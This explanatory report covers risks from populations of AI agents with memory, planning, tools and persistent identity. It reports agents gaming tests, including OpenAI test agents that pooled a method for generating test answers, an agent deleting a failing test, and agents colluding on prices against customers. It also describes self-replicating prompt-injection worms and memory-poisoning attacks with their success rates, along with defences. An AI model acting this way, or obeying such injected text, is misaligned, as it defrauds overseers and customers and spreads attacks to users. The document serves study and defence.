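# Population-level risks from AI agents with planning, memory, tools and persistent identity

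## What memory, planning, tools and lasting identity change when there are many agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions towards a goal. Companies now run thousands of agents, often on the same network and with access to the same files, so one agent can read text that another left behind. Agents that can affect one another form a population, even if nobody designed them to work together. A population-level risk is a chance of harm that depends on how those agents interact, so adding up the risks each agent poses separately would miss it.

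In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's study of the agents' records, about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on a board they had set up themselves. This communication makes the case different from 1,200 agents each misbehaving alone, and the difference starts with how a single agent works.

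### The model and the loop around it

A language model on its own is a function that takes in text (the prompt) and returns text. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as f(p) → a, where f is the model, p is the prompt and a is the answer. Nothing carries over to the next call, because answering does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the software around it puts the earlier turns into each new prompt.

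Engineers call the software around an agent's model the harness. It assembles a prompt, calls the model and reads the answer. If the answer requests an action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. For example, if an agent is asked to find out why a website is down, the first call may produce a request to read the server's log. The harness fetches the log and adds it to the prompt, and the second call may produce a request to restart the database. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes the model as "no longer the entire application", and two agents built on the same model can have quite different abilities.

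A model's context is the text it receives on a given call, including instructions, earlier steps and the results of actions. Its size is limited. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. When the run ends, its context is lost, and only what the agent or its harness has stored elsewhere remains.

*From Language to Action* (2025), a review of the field, divides an agent into profile, memory, planning and action. These parts correspond closely to lasting identity, memory, planning and tools, the four capabilities that matter most once there are many agents.

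Persistent memory is stored information that an agent can read again after its current context or run has ended. For example, a software travel agent notes on Monday that its user is allergic to nuts, and a new run on Friday reads the note before ordering a meal. Engineers also use "memory" for information that doesn't last this long. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts the conversation itself as one kind of memory and a store that lasts for a single session as another, but the Friday run couldn't read Monday's note from either.

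Planning means choosing and revising a sequence of steps towards a goal several actions away. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate it with the Game of 24, in which a player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In a method called "tree of thoughts", the harness prompts the model for several possible first steps, then prompts it to judge how promising each one looks. The harness pursues the better ones and goes back when a line fails. This method solved 74% of the puzzles.

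Tool use means acting through software such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands), email or a payment account. Tools let an agent send a letter promising a refund and pay the money, rather than only draft the letter.

A persistent identity is a name, persona, account or key that lets others recognise an agent as the same one over time. For example, a shop's customers may write to an assistant called Mira at the same email address for months, although a new instance writes each reply.

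| Capability | What it changes for one agent | What it changes for a population |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Notes and lessons outlast the run | Discoveries accumulate, and agents that start later can pick them up |
| Planning | The agent can pursue a goal through many steps | Agents can divide the work and avoid searching the same ground twice |
| Tool use | Its text becomes action | One agent's message can become another agent's action |
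| Persistent identity | Others know it again | Agents can earn reputations, and can delegate tasks and authority |

Agents can share a memory, such as a folder, code repository or web forum that several of them can read and write. Any such place also lets them communicate, whether or not anyone intended it to. An operator who gives a hundred agents one folder for their notes may not have considered that the agents can also use it to send each other messages.

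### Four things that "the same agent" can mean

Suppose an agent called Mira writes to a customer on Monday and again on Friday. Whether the same agent wrote both times depends on what counts as the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configuration that makes it a particular agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has lent it. People switch between these meanings when they talk about agents.

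Two agents may be the same in the sense that they have the same weights. Weights are data, so whoever holds them can copy them and run any number of instances at once. This means weights can't identify a particular agent. Mira, for example, has the same weights as a great many assistants for other firms. It is also hard for outsiders to check which weights a service uses. Developers publish descriptions of their models, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, these give no cryptographic guarantee that a service runs the model described.

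The running instance may be the same, but the one running on Friday is almost certainly not the one that was running on Monday. An operator can copy the software package an instance runs in, along with its context, but the two copies then receive different inputs and diverge. An instance can also hand on its notes and unfinished work, as one of the OpenAI agents of July 2026 did when it passed its research to a successor. Security systems can issue a short-lived certificate to a single process, which makes the instance the hardest of the four to forge. The certificate proves which process the other party is dealing with, but not what that process will do next.

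Customers who talk about "Mira" mostly mean the persona, which is text. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows formally that an agent can have the name Alice merely because the word "Alice" is in its instructions or in a part of its context that the harness keeps in place. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes a working agent called Ada that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Ada's identity is stored in a document, the Card, which contains a fixed sentence about who Ada is and eleven values. The software inserts the Card into every session and fetches relevant memories from earlier ones. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the design would work with another company's model. Anyone who can read such a file can copy it, and can change who Ada is if they can also edit it. An attacker may not need the file, since the model can mistake text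 hidden in a web page or an email for instructions once it enters the context, which is known as prompt injection.

Finally, there is the account or key, which is the only part of an agent's identity that most other computer systems can detect. Owners can share, transfer, replace or cancel a key, and a thief can use it as well as its owner can. According to survey figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give their agents identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which makes several agents look like one in the organisation's logs.

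The philosopher David Chalmers offers another candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that a user's conversation partner is an entity tied to the thread of memory in the conversation, rather than the abstract model or the instance on the hardware. This fits fairly well with how people treat Mira, but it does not make her unique, because a stored thread can be copied like any other text.

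Reputation attaches to a name or a key, but behaviour comes from weights, instructions and memory, so one agent can earn trust that another later benefits from by using the same name or key. Switching an agent off is also ambiguous, because an operator can end the instance and later find the persona running again from its file, or cancel the key and leave the instance running without it. When agent A passes a job to B and B passes part of it to C, each step should narrow what the next agent may do, and the service that receives C's request should be able to trace the permission back to a person. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace permission this way.

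### When one agent's discovery becomes everyone's

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful shortcut during its run, such as a way to pass a test without doing the work. If the agents cannot communicate, the expected number that end up with the shortcut is 1,200 × 0.001, or 1.2. Testing one agent thoroughly and multiplying its chance of finding it by 1,200 would give the same figure.

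If all 1,200 agents read and write in one shared channel, they all have the shortcut as soon as one finds it. Each agent misses it with probability 0.999, so all 1,200 miss it with probability 0.999^1,200, or about 0.30. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 70%, and the expected number of agents that have it is 0.699 × 1,200, or about 839.

With or without the channel, at least one agent finds the shortcut 70% of the time. In isolation, usually no agent has it or only one or two do, whereas with the channel either none or all have it, so the average of 839 never actually occurs. Population size also matters more with the channel. If N agents each succeed with probability p, the average number with the shortcut is Np in isolation and N × (1 − (1 − p)^N) with the channel, which is close to N²p as long as Np is small. With 100 agents, the two averages are 0.1 and 9.5. Doubling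 the population doubles the first and nearly quadruples the second.

All this rests on assumptions, and the result is sensitive to each of them.

The full effect requires the agents' finds to be independent, but copies of one model with similar instructions will tend to try similar things, which weakens it. If the 1,200 agents fell into 12 groups of 100 whose members always succeeded or failed together, the chance of any discovery would drop to 1.2% and the pooled expectation to about 14. If all 1,200 succeeded or failed together, the expectation would be 1.2 with or without the channel. Planning strengthens the effect. Suppose the shortcut lies in one of 1,000 places and each agent has time to search one. If the agents choose at random, they will all miss it 30% of the time, but if they use the channel to divide up the places, one of them is certain to find it.

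The full effect also requires everyone to use the channel. If 300 agents use it and the other 900 neither read nor write there, the expectation falls to about 79. With a quarter of the participants, the effect is less than a tenth as large, because the channel has fewer contributors as well as fewer readers. Real populations also use channels unevenly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026, and only 1,200 of them were on the board.

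Every agent also has to be able to act on what it reads. If the shortcut needs a permission that only one agent in ten has, some 84 agents can exploit it and the rest only know about it. What agents believe can matter as much as what they are permitted to do. METR found that the OpenAI agents pooled a method for generating the answers to their test tasks but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject any answer produced that way.

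### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

An emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that nobody specified and that comes from the members' interactions. Some traffic jams are everyday examples. On a crowded motorway, each driver brakes a little harder than the driver in front, and the braking grows as it passes back down the line until cars stop, even though there has been no accident. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, gives traffic waves as one of his examples and borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different" to mean that knowledge of each component is not always enough to predict the whole. To predict the jam, one would need to know how close together the cars were as well as how each car behaves.

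Not all surprising behaviour in an agent is a population-level risk. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes behaviour that emerges when a single agent interacts with its tools, memory and surroundings from behaviour that emerges among several agents. An agent that fails a software test and then works out, alone, that it can delete the test is an example of the first kind, and a good trial of that agent with its tools could catch the problem.

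Bank supervisors have dealt with the distinction for longer than AI researchers have. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements, Crockett (2000) disputed the maxim that the financial system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. To see how the maxim can fail, suppose a bank owns assets worth 100, owes 90, and must keep its capital (the difference) at a tenth of its assets. If prices fall by 2%, the bank has assets of 98 and capital of 8, so it sells assets worth 18 to pay off debt, which leaves capital of 8 against assets of 80. This is prudent for one bank and barely affects prices. But if every bank holds similar assets and does the same, the sales push prices down. Another fall of 2% cuts each bank's capital to 6.4, and each must sell a further 14.4.

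No bank in this story broke a rule or took a foolish risk, and an inspector who checked each one separately would have approved of every sale. After the crash of 2007–8, *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009) called the belief that safe banks add up to a safe system "a fallacy of composition". It added that the danger grows when the same thing drives everyone's behaviour, as it can with agents that share one set of weights. Their similarity makes them worse at pooling discoveries, as the 12 groups showed, but more likely to all do the same thing at once. The parallel is limited because banks in a crisis affect one another mainly through prices, while agents can write to each other and so can cooperate deliberately as well as act in step by accident.

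*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models agents that can send each other messages and proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that some pairs of agents are unsafe together even though each agent is safe on every input. To illustrate, suppose two agents share a budget of 1,000 and each has permission to spend up to 600. Neither can overdraw the account alone, whatever it is asked to do, but together they can. The theorem does not establish how often such pairs occur in practice, and they may well be rare among many ordinary combinations of agents.

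Even if each agent passes its own test, the group still needs to be tested. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting all the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in the configuration they will have in use, and letting them interact over many rounds. Group failures need time to appear and spread, so tests made of single questions and answers will generally miss them. This costs far more than testing one agent, and testing one configuration may not be enough. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports experiments in which agents handled cases in sequence and the researchers changed only the order of the agents. With Llama 3B, a very small model by current standards, the approval rate varied by 59 percentage points. The paper reports that the effect persists in larger models, and argues that testers should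 publish the spread of results across orderings because such a system has no single score.

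## 2023 and 2024: how news and malicious instructions spread between agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) ran 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville for two game days. The agents cooked breakfast, went to work and chatted when they met. All of them ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very weak model by current standards. The researchers mainly wanted believable characters for games and social research, but they also measured how far two pieces of news spread from agent to agent. Others soon reused the agents' memory design to test whether malicious instructions would spread the same way.

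### How the agents of Smallville remembered

Each agent started with a paragraph about its job, family and friends. From then on, the software recorded whatever the agent did or noticed as short dated sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty". This list, the memory stream, soon grew too long for a prompt, so before each call the software chose the entries that seemed most useful. It scored every entry on three things:

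- Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry, so it halves in a little under six days.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the model gives when the entry is new. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The software converts both texts into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings give similar numbers, and compares the lists.

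The software rescaled each score to between 0 and 1, added the three and put the entries with the highest totals into the prompt. Suppose two agents are discussing their plans for the week. Yesterday's party invitation might score 0.9 for recency, 0.6 for importance and 0.8 for relevance, for a total of 2.3. This morning's breakfast might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.2, so the invitation is more likely to reach the prompt. Retrieving an entry also reset its recency, which made it more likely to be retrieved again.

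The agent reflected whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The software showed the model the 100 latest entries and asked which questions they could answer. It then retrieved entries relevant to those questions and asked the model to draw conclusions and cite the supporting entries by number. For example, several entries described a student called Klaus reading and writing, and the model concluded that he was dedicated to his research.

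Each morning the model also planned an agent's day, first in five to eight parts, then in hour-long blocks and finally in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent such as Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. An agent could revise its plan when it noticed something new.

Agents stored their conclusions and plans in the same stream as their observations, so a remark an agent heard in the morning could shape a conclusion by evening and a plan the next day. When the researchers removed reflection, then planning as well, and finally all access to the stream, human judges found the agents' answers less believable at each step.

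### News of a party and a candidacy

At the start, only Isabella, who worked at the café, had a memory entry about throwing a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam had one about running for mayor. Two game days later, the researchers interviewed all 25 agents. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about the candidacy. When an agent claimed to know, the researchers searched its memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news. They found no invented claims.

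Network density, the share of possible pairs in which both agents know of each other, also rose, from 0.167 to 0.74. The 25 agents form 300 possible pairs, so the number of acquainted pairs went from about 50 to 222.

Isabella's invitation reached 12 agents, but only five came to the party. Three others had conflicting commitments, and four told the researchers they were interested but had not planned to go. Agents could carry the news from one conversation to the next with memory alone, but they also needed planning to turn up at the café at five o'clock.

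The spread was emergent, since nobody had written a rule for the agents to pass news on. Its speed is weak evidence of how fast news would spread in other populations, because the counts come from one small town over two days, and Park and colleagues thought the model's training had made the agents unusually cooperative.

### Instructions that copy themselves

News of the party spread only when one agent mentioned it, another agent's software stored and later retrieved it, and the model then repeated it. A malicious instruction can go through the same steps. It has an advantage over gossip because it can include a command to repeat it, which makes it a self-replicating prompt injection.

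Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested whether malicious instructions could spread between email assistants. They built a worm, which is malicious software that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, and named it Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988. The assistants wrote drafts using retrieval-augmented generation, which means they searched the user's mailbox for related messages and added them to the prompt, so the mailbox served as persistent memory. If the search returned a message containing the malicious instructions, the model could copy them into the new draft, along with private details from other emails. Once the user sent that draft, the recipient's mailbox contained the instructions too.

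The researchers built 20 mailboxes of 100 messages each from the published emails of Enron, a former American energy company. When the software supplied 20 emails as context, the whole sequence worked for about a fifth of the replies and expanded drafts, so the worm could be expected to reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. The researchers also tested chains of 20 assistants in which the prompt always included the poisoned message. Copying and data theft both succeeded more than 90% of the time until the 11th hand-over, then success rates fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the prompt.

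The researchers did all this in a laboratory, on an application they had written themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the work as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has been observed on public email systems. The victim doesn't have to click on anything, but the application has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. A user who read the draft before sending it might have noticed something odd.

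In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents, with much simpler interactions. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. In each round the software paired them at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and kept a copy of the image. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and produce a harmful text when they saw it. In the run with a million agents, almost all of them were producing that text after 27 to 31 rounds.

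To save computation, the researchers planted the image in 1,024 of the million agents. In smaller populations they started from a single agent, and the image still reached nearly every agent. The result depended on tuning the image to the agents' models, and malicious text alone infected no agents in their tests. Splitting the population evenly between two models did not stop the spread, because the researchers could tune the image to both.

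In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns similar to Smallville, with 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The agents ran on GPT-4o and used the retrieval system of Park and colleagues. One agent began with a self-copying instruction. The instruction reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20, so doubling the population added less than two turns.

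This worked only when the text was also written to inflate its importance rating, a score meant to separate significant events, such as break-ups, from routine ones, such as breakfast. Without that wording, GPT-4o gave the text an average rating of 1.94 out of 10. Other memories then crowded it out of the three that the software retrieved, and the infection died out within about three turns.

Lee and Tiwari also ran small teams of agents that passed work from one to the next. GPT-4o was easier to infect than the older GPT-3.5, mainly because it copied the malicious text and followed its instructions more accurately. Better models may recognise more attacks, but they spread the ones they miss more reliably.

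Later demonstrations targeted software that people actually use. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes one called AgentHopper, in which the instruction spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. *AgentWorm* (2026) reproduced the runtime of OpenClaw, a personal agent, and achieved self-copying attacks with five different models. It predicts that attacks will spread more slowly and succeed less often at each step outside the laboratory, because other messages in real channels make the malicious one less prominent and platforms may shorten or filter it.

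### When an infection lasts and when it dies out

Epidemiologists have a simple model for diseases that people can catch again after recovering, and it fits these experiments fairly well. Let p be the share of agents that carry the instruction. Then

dp/dt = βp(1 − p) − γp

The first term represents new infections, which require an infected agent to meet an uninfected one, so p is multiplied by 1 − p. β is the rate at which such contact passes the instruction on. The second term represents recoveries, and γ is the rate at which infected agents lose the instruction. The infection stops growing when the two terms are equal, at p = 1 − γ/β. If γ is larger than β, this value is negative and the infection dies out.

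With β = 0.5 per round, the outcome depends on γ as follows.

| γ per round | Average time an agent stays infected | Agents it infects in that time, early on | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 rounds | 5 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 100 rounds | 50 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 rounds | 0.83 | 0% |

In a population of agents, β combines how often agents exchange messages with how likely the recipient is to store the text, retrieve it and obey it. The one-in-five figure for Morris II measures part of this chain. γ covers every way an agent can lose the instruction, such as deletion, competition from other memories or a clean-up by the operator.

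Persistent memory moves a population from the first row of the table to the second. Ending the run removes a malicious instruction from an agent with no memory beyond that run, but an agent that has stored the instruction in its notes is reinfected when it reads them on the next run.

A larger memory does not always help the infection spread. In one set of runs by Gu and colleagues, the share of agents producing the harmful text at round 16 was 54% when each album held two images, 88% when it held six, and 78% when it held ten. In a larger album, the bad image stayed longer, which lowered γ, but it also competed with more harmless images, which lowered β.

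Population size makes little difference to how quickly an infection spreads. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, an infection that starts in one agent out of a thousand reaches 40% of them after about 17 rounds. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 34. The difference is only 17 rounds because the number of infected agents grows exponentially at first.

The same formula gives the share of agents that defenders need to make immune, for example by using a model that always refuses the instruction. Immunity leaves the infection fewer agents to move to. The infection dies out once 80% of agents are immune in the first row of the table, and 98% in the second.

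The model treats p as a continuous quantity, but an infection that starts in one agent can die out by chance, as happens about one time in five in the first row. The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, but most real agents deal with only a few partners, which slows the spread. A message on a shared board, however, can reach all its readers at once.

The equation also has constant β and γ, but in practice they change. Copies degrade, as they did after the 11th assistant in the Morris II chains, and operators who notice an attack will clean up faster. Agents with the same weights also tend to share weaknesses, so a single flaw may expose them all until a fix protects nearly all of them. The model is useful mainly for showing which changes matter. Forecasting spread in a particular population would require measured rates, which nobody has for most real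 deployments.

### How an untrusted note becomes a trusted belief

Park and colleagues warned in 2023 of "memory hacking", in which a crafted conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it did not. Researchers now call the broader problem memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or malicious content into an agent's long-term memory and the agent acts on it in later sessions. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites a 2025 attack, MINJA, that planted malicious records through ordinary queries alone and succeeded 76.8% of the time. The problem became more pressing as agents with lasting memories, like those tested in *Agents of Chaos* in early 2026, went onto the open internet.

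Text can poison an agent's memory even if it doesn't copy itself or look like an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for text to get into long-term memory. A message can tell the agent to remember something. The agent's standing instructions can tell it to save whatever seems useful. The software can summarise a long session when the context fills up (compaction). Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable written procedure.

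Compaction, in which a model summarises a session when its context fills up, is the clearest example of how a note gains trust. Suppose an AI travel agent reads 30 web pages, and one of them claims that the user's employer books all its hotels through a certain site. The model writes in its summary, "The employer books hotels through this site," but leaves out that the claim came from a stranger's web page. The next week, a new instance reads that sentence in its own notes, beside things the user actually said, and has no reason to treat it differently.

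Sharing notes makes this worse. If a second agent reads the note, books through the site and records that it did, a third agent will find two entries that agree. They look like independent evidence, but both come from the same page.

Dash and colleagues tested attacks of this general kind on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. On average, 34% of attacks got their content into OpenClaw's memory, and 17% of those then affected a later session. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives overall success rates of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

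Both systems ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap came from their memory designs. Hermes saves memories more freely and puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. The experiment tested only this model, and in some domains, including email and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the poisoned text directly instead of letting it find the text with a tool.

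More recent models are still vulnerable. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one poisoned passage to material an agent read during its first task, then tracked the agent's behaviour in later tasks. They compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model. Depending on the system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks. After an AI optimiser adapted the wording to each memory system, the range was 9% to 46%. The adapted texts also worked on three other models, though none of the four models was the strongest of its time.

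Four of the five systems stored at least part of the poison almost every time. Of these four, A-MEM returned it in about 90% of later sessions, while Graphiti returned it in only about a third because it retrieves short facts instead of whole episodes.

Yang and colleagues also distinguished poison that persists, meaning that the agent keeps retrieving the original entry, from poison that propagates. Poison propagates within a single agent's memory when the agent acts on the entry and the software then saves a record of that session as a new entry with the same content. With the adapted texts in A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one such copy. An operator who deleted only the original entry would have left the copies in place.

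A long, harmless history gave some protection. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, the attacker succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none on one of the systems. But each run included many tasks, so with Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

### Memories that change without an attacker

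An agent's beliefs can also go wrong without an attack. In Smallville, Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but when the researchers asked her about this, she added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. Her own interests gradually shifted, and she eventually told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature.

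*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts a fact, from procedural drift, in which an agent gradually reinforces a poor way of working. The paper offers a framework and does not measure how fast drift happens, but small errors compound. If each rewriting preserves a fact with probability 0.98, and errors are independent and never corrected, the fact survives 50 rewritings with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. That figure is too low for an agent that regularly checks its notes against the world, but about right for one that only rereads its own summaries.

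Smallville kept the original observations in the memory stream, and each reflection pointed to the entries behind it, so someone could trace a strange conclusion back to its source. Many newer systems update, merge or delete entries to save space and keep retrieval fast, so the originals may be lost. When an agent rewrites its memory, mistakes in the old version carry over into the next one, whereas a mistake in looking something up in a fixed set of documents affects only one answer.

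Stored procedures carry an extra risk because Hermes can revise them after use and, according to Dash and colleagues, treats steps that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step therefore becomes more firmly established each time it runs without an error. In their tests, 58% of attempts to plant such a step succeeded, and 62% of the planted steps affected a later session.

### What current defences catch

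The defences proposed in the early studies worked well against the attacks tested there. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that looks for model outputs suspiciously similar to the inputs, a sign of self-replicating text. It caught every worm in their tests and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless messages. It would probably work less well against poisoning, because a summary can repeat a false claim in entirely different words.

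Lee and Tiwari tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it. The labels alone lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Combining them with marks that separated agents' text from users' text stopped every attack, but the researchers had written the attacks by hand and expected automatically generated ones to succeed more often.

Detectors designed for prompt injection miss many attempts at memory poisoning. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 68% of attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that stated a plausible falsehood, because a false statement about how a company books its hotels looks just like a true one. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 62%.

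For this reason, some researchers judge an entry by its origin. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* finds that attackers can manipulate a trust score based on content, because a confident-sounding falsehood scores well. Its alternative gives each entry the lower of two scores, one for content and one for origin, and keeps the origin score attached when agents summarize the information or pass it on. If web pages have an origin score of 0.2, the claim about the hotel site can never score above 0.2, however plausible it sounds or however often it is summarized. Lam and colleagues also propose having the software check new entries for consistency before adding them to memory.

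*When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) noted that there were still few defences built specifically for memory. These defences also have a drawback, because an agent that distrusts everything it reads will learn little from it. Dash and colleagues found that free saving and automatic retrieval, which made Hermes easier to poison, are also features designers add to help agents with long tasks.

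## 2024 to 2026: cooperation and collusion in repeated dealings

Two agents that will never meet again have little to gain from treating each other well. If they expect to meet again and can remember what happened, each can base its behaviour on how the other behaved before. This can stop agents from cheating each other or exhausting a shared resource. It can also let the agents of competing sellers keep prices high. Researchers have been testing language models for both cooperation and collusion since 2024.

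### Why repeated dealings differ from single ones

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets R = 3 points if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). In a single game, two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

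Now suppose they keep playing, and a point in the next round is worth δ points in this one. δ can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. Each player cooperates until the other cheats. In every round after that, it recognises the cheat with probability q and defects, and otherwise it cooperates.

A player that always cooperates earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to

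R/(1 − δ)

A player that always defects gets T in the first round. In each later round it gets P if the other player recognises it and T if not, so its total is

T + δ[qP + (1 − q)T]/(1 − δ)

Cooperation can last if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

qδ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, q must be at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. At that δ, a cooperator earns 30 points in total, while a cheat earns 35.6 if q is 0.4 and 24.8 if q is 0.7.

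Recognizing a cheat takes both memory and a stable identity, so memory does little to deter an agent that can change its name at will. If an agent finds its record of the cheat 80% of the time, and the cheat is still using the same name 70% of the time, q is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is only just enough.

The derivation assumes that players care only about their own points, never defect by accident, never accuse an innocent partner and never forgive a cheat they recognise. Even when the condition holds, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who always defect also have no reason to change.

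It also assumes that recognition is drawn independently in each round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which a single detection permanently ends cooperation. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, the chance of detecting each act of cheating then needs to be only 0.11, so a permanent record can make up for poor detection.

The condition is the same whether or not the cooperation harms outsiders. In the model of Keppo and colleagues, the players are two sellers, who cooperate by charging a high price and defect by undercutting. If each seller always sees the other's prices, the model's condition for cooperation is the one above with q = 1. Stable names and good records, which help agents keep their agreements, therefore also help them collude against customers.

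### The first experiments

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents fish the same lake. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. The researchers also ran versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river, and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months.

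Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best, with a success rate of 53%. Many smaller models used up the resource in the first month. When a newcomer with instructions to care only about its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the rate fell to 33%. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%.

Much of this failure could be seen by testing agents individually. The researchers asked each model, on its own, to choose a sustainable catch, and the scores explained 92% of the variation between models in how long their groups survived. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount helped groups survive four months longer on average. The researchers attribute this improvement to a moral habit of asking "what if everybody does that?", but the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which weaker models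 struggled to calculate.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The competitive price in this market was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

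The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit mattered most and led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and prices still averaged about 1.69.

The agents' notes influenced their prices. When the researchers rewound a run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, as a theory of punishment would predict, but only weakly. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one firm was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next round.

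Motwani and colleagues studied a more deliberate kind of collusion in 2024, in which agents hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

### What happens when users copy successful agents

Owners can also change a population by replacing agents that do badly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied cooperation over generations of agents, using small populations and two-player games. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers larger populations and games with many players.

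Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote strategies for three games and then turned them into short programs. Each model was told to put the group first in some strategies ("collective") and its own user first in others ("selfish"). In the simplest game, each player can contribute a point to a pot, which the software doubles and divides equally. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and in the third, players harvest a resource that regrows. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't tell who had cheated.

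The researchers then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and an attitude. After each generation of games, every user looked at one random other user and might copy that user's choice. The chance of copying was 50% if both had earned the same and rose to 73% if the other user was ahead by the most the game allowed. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on the size of the groups that played together.

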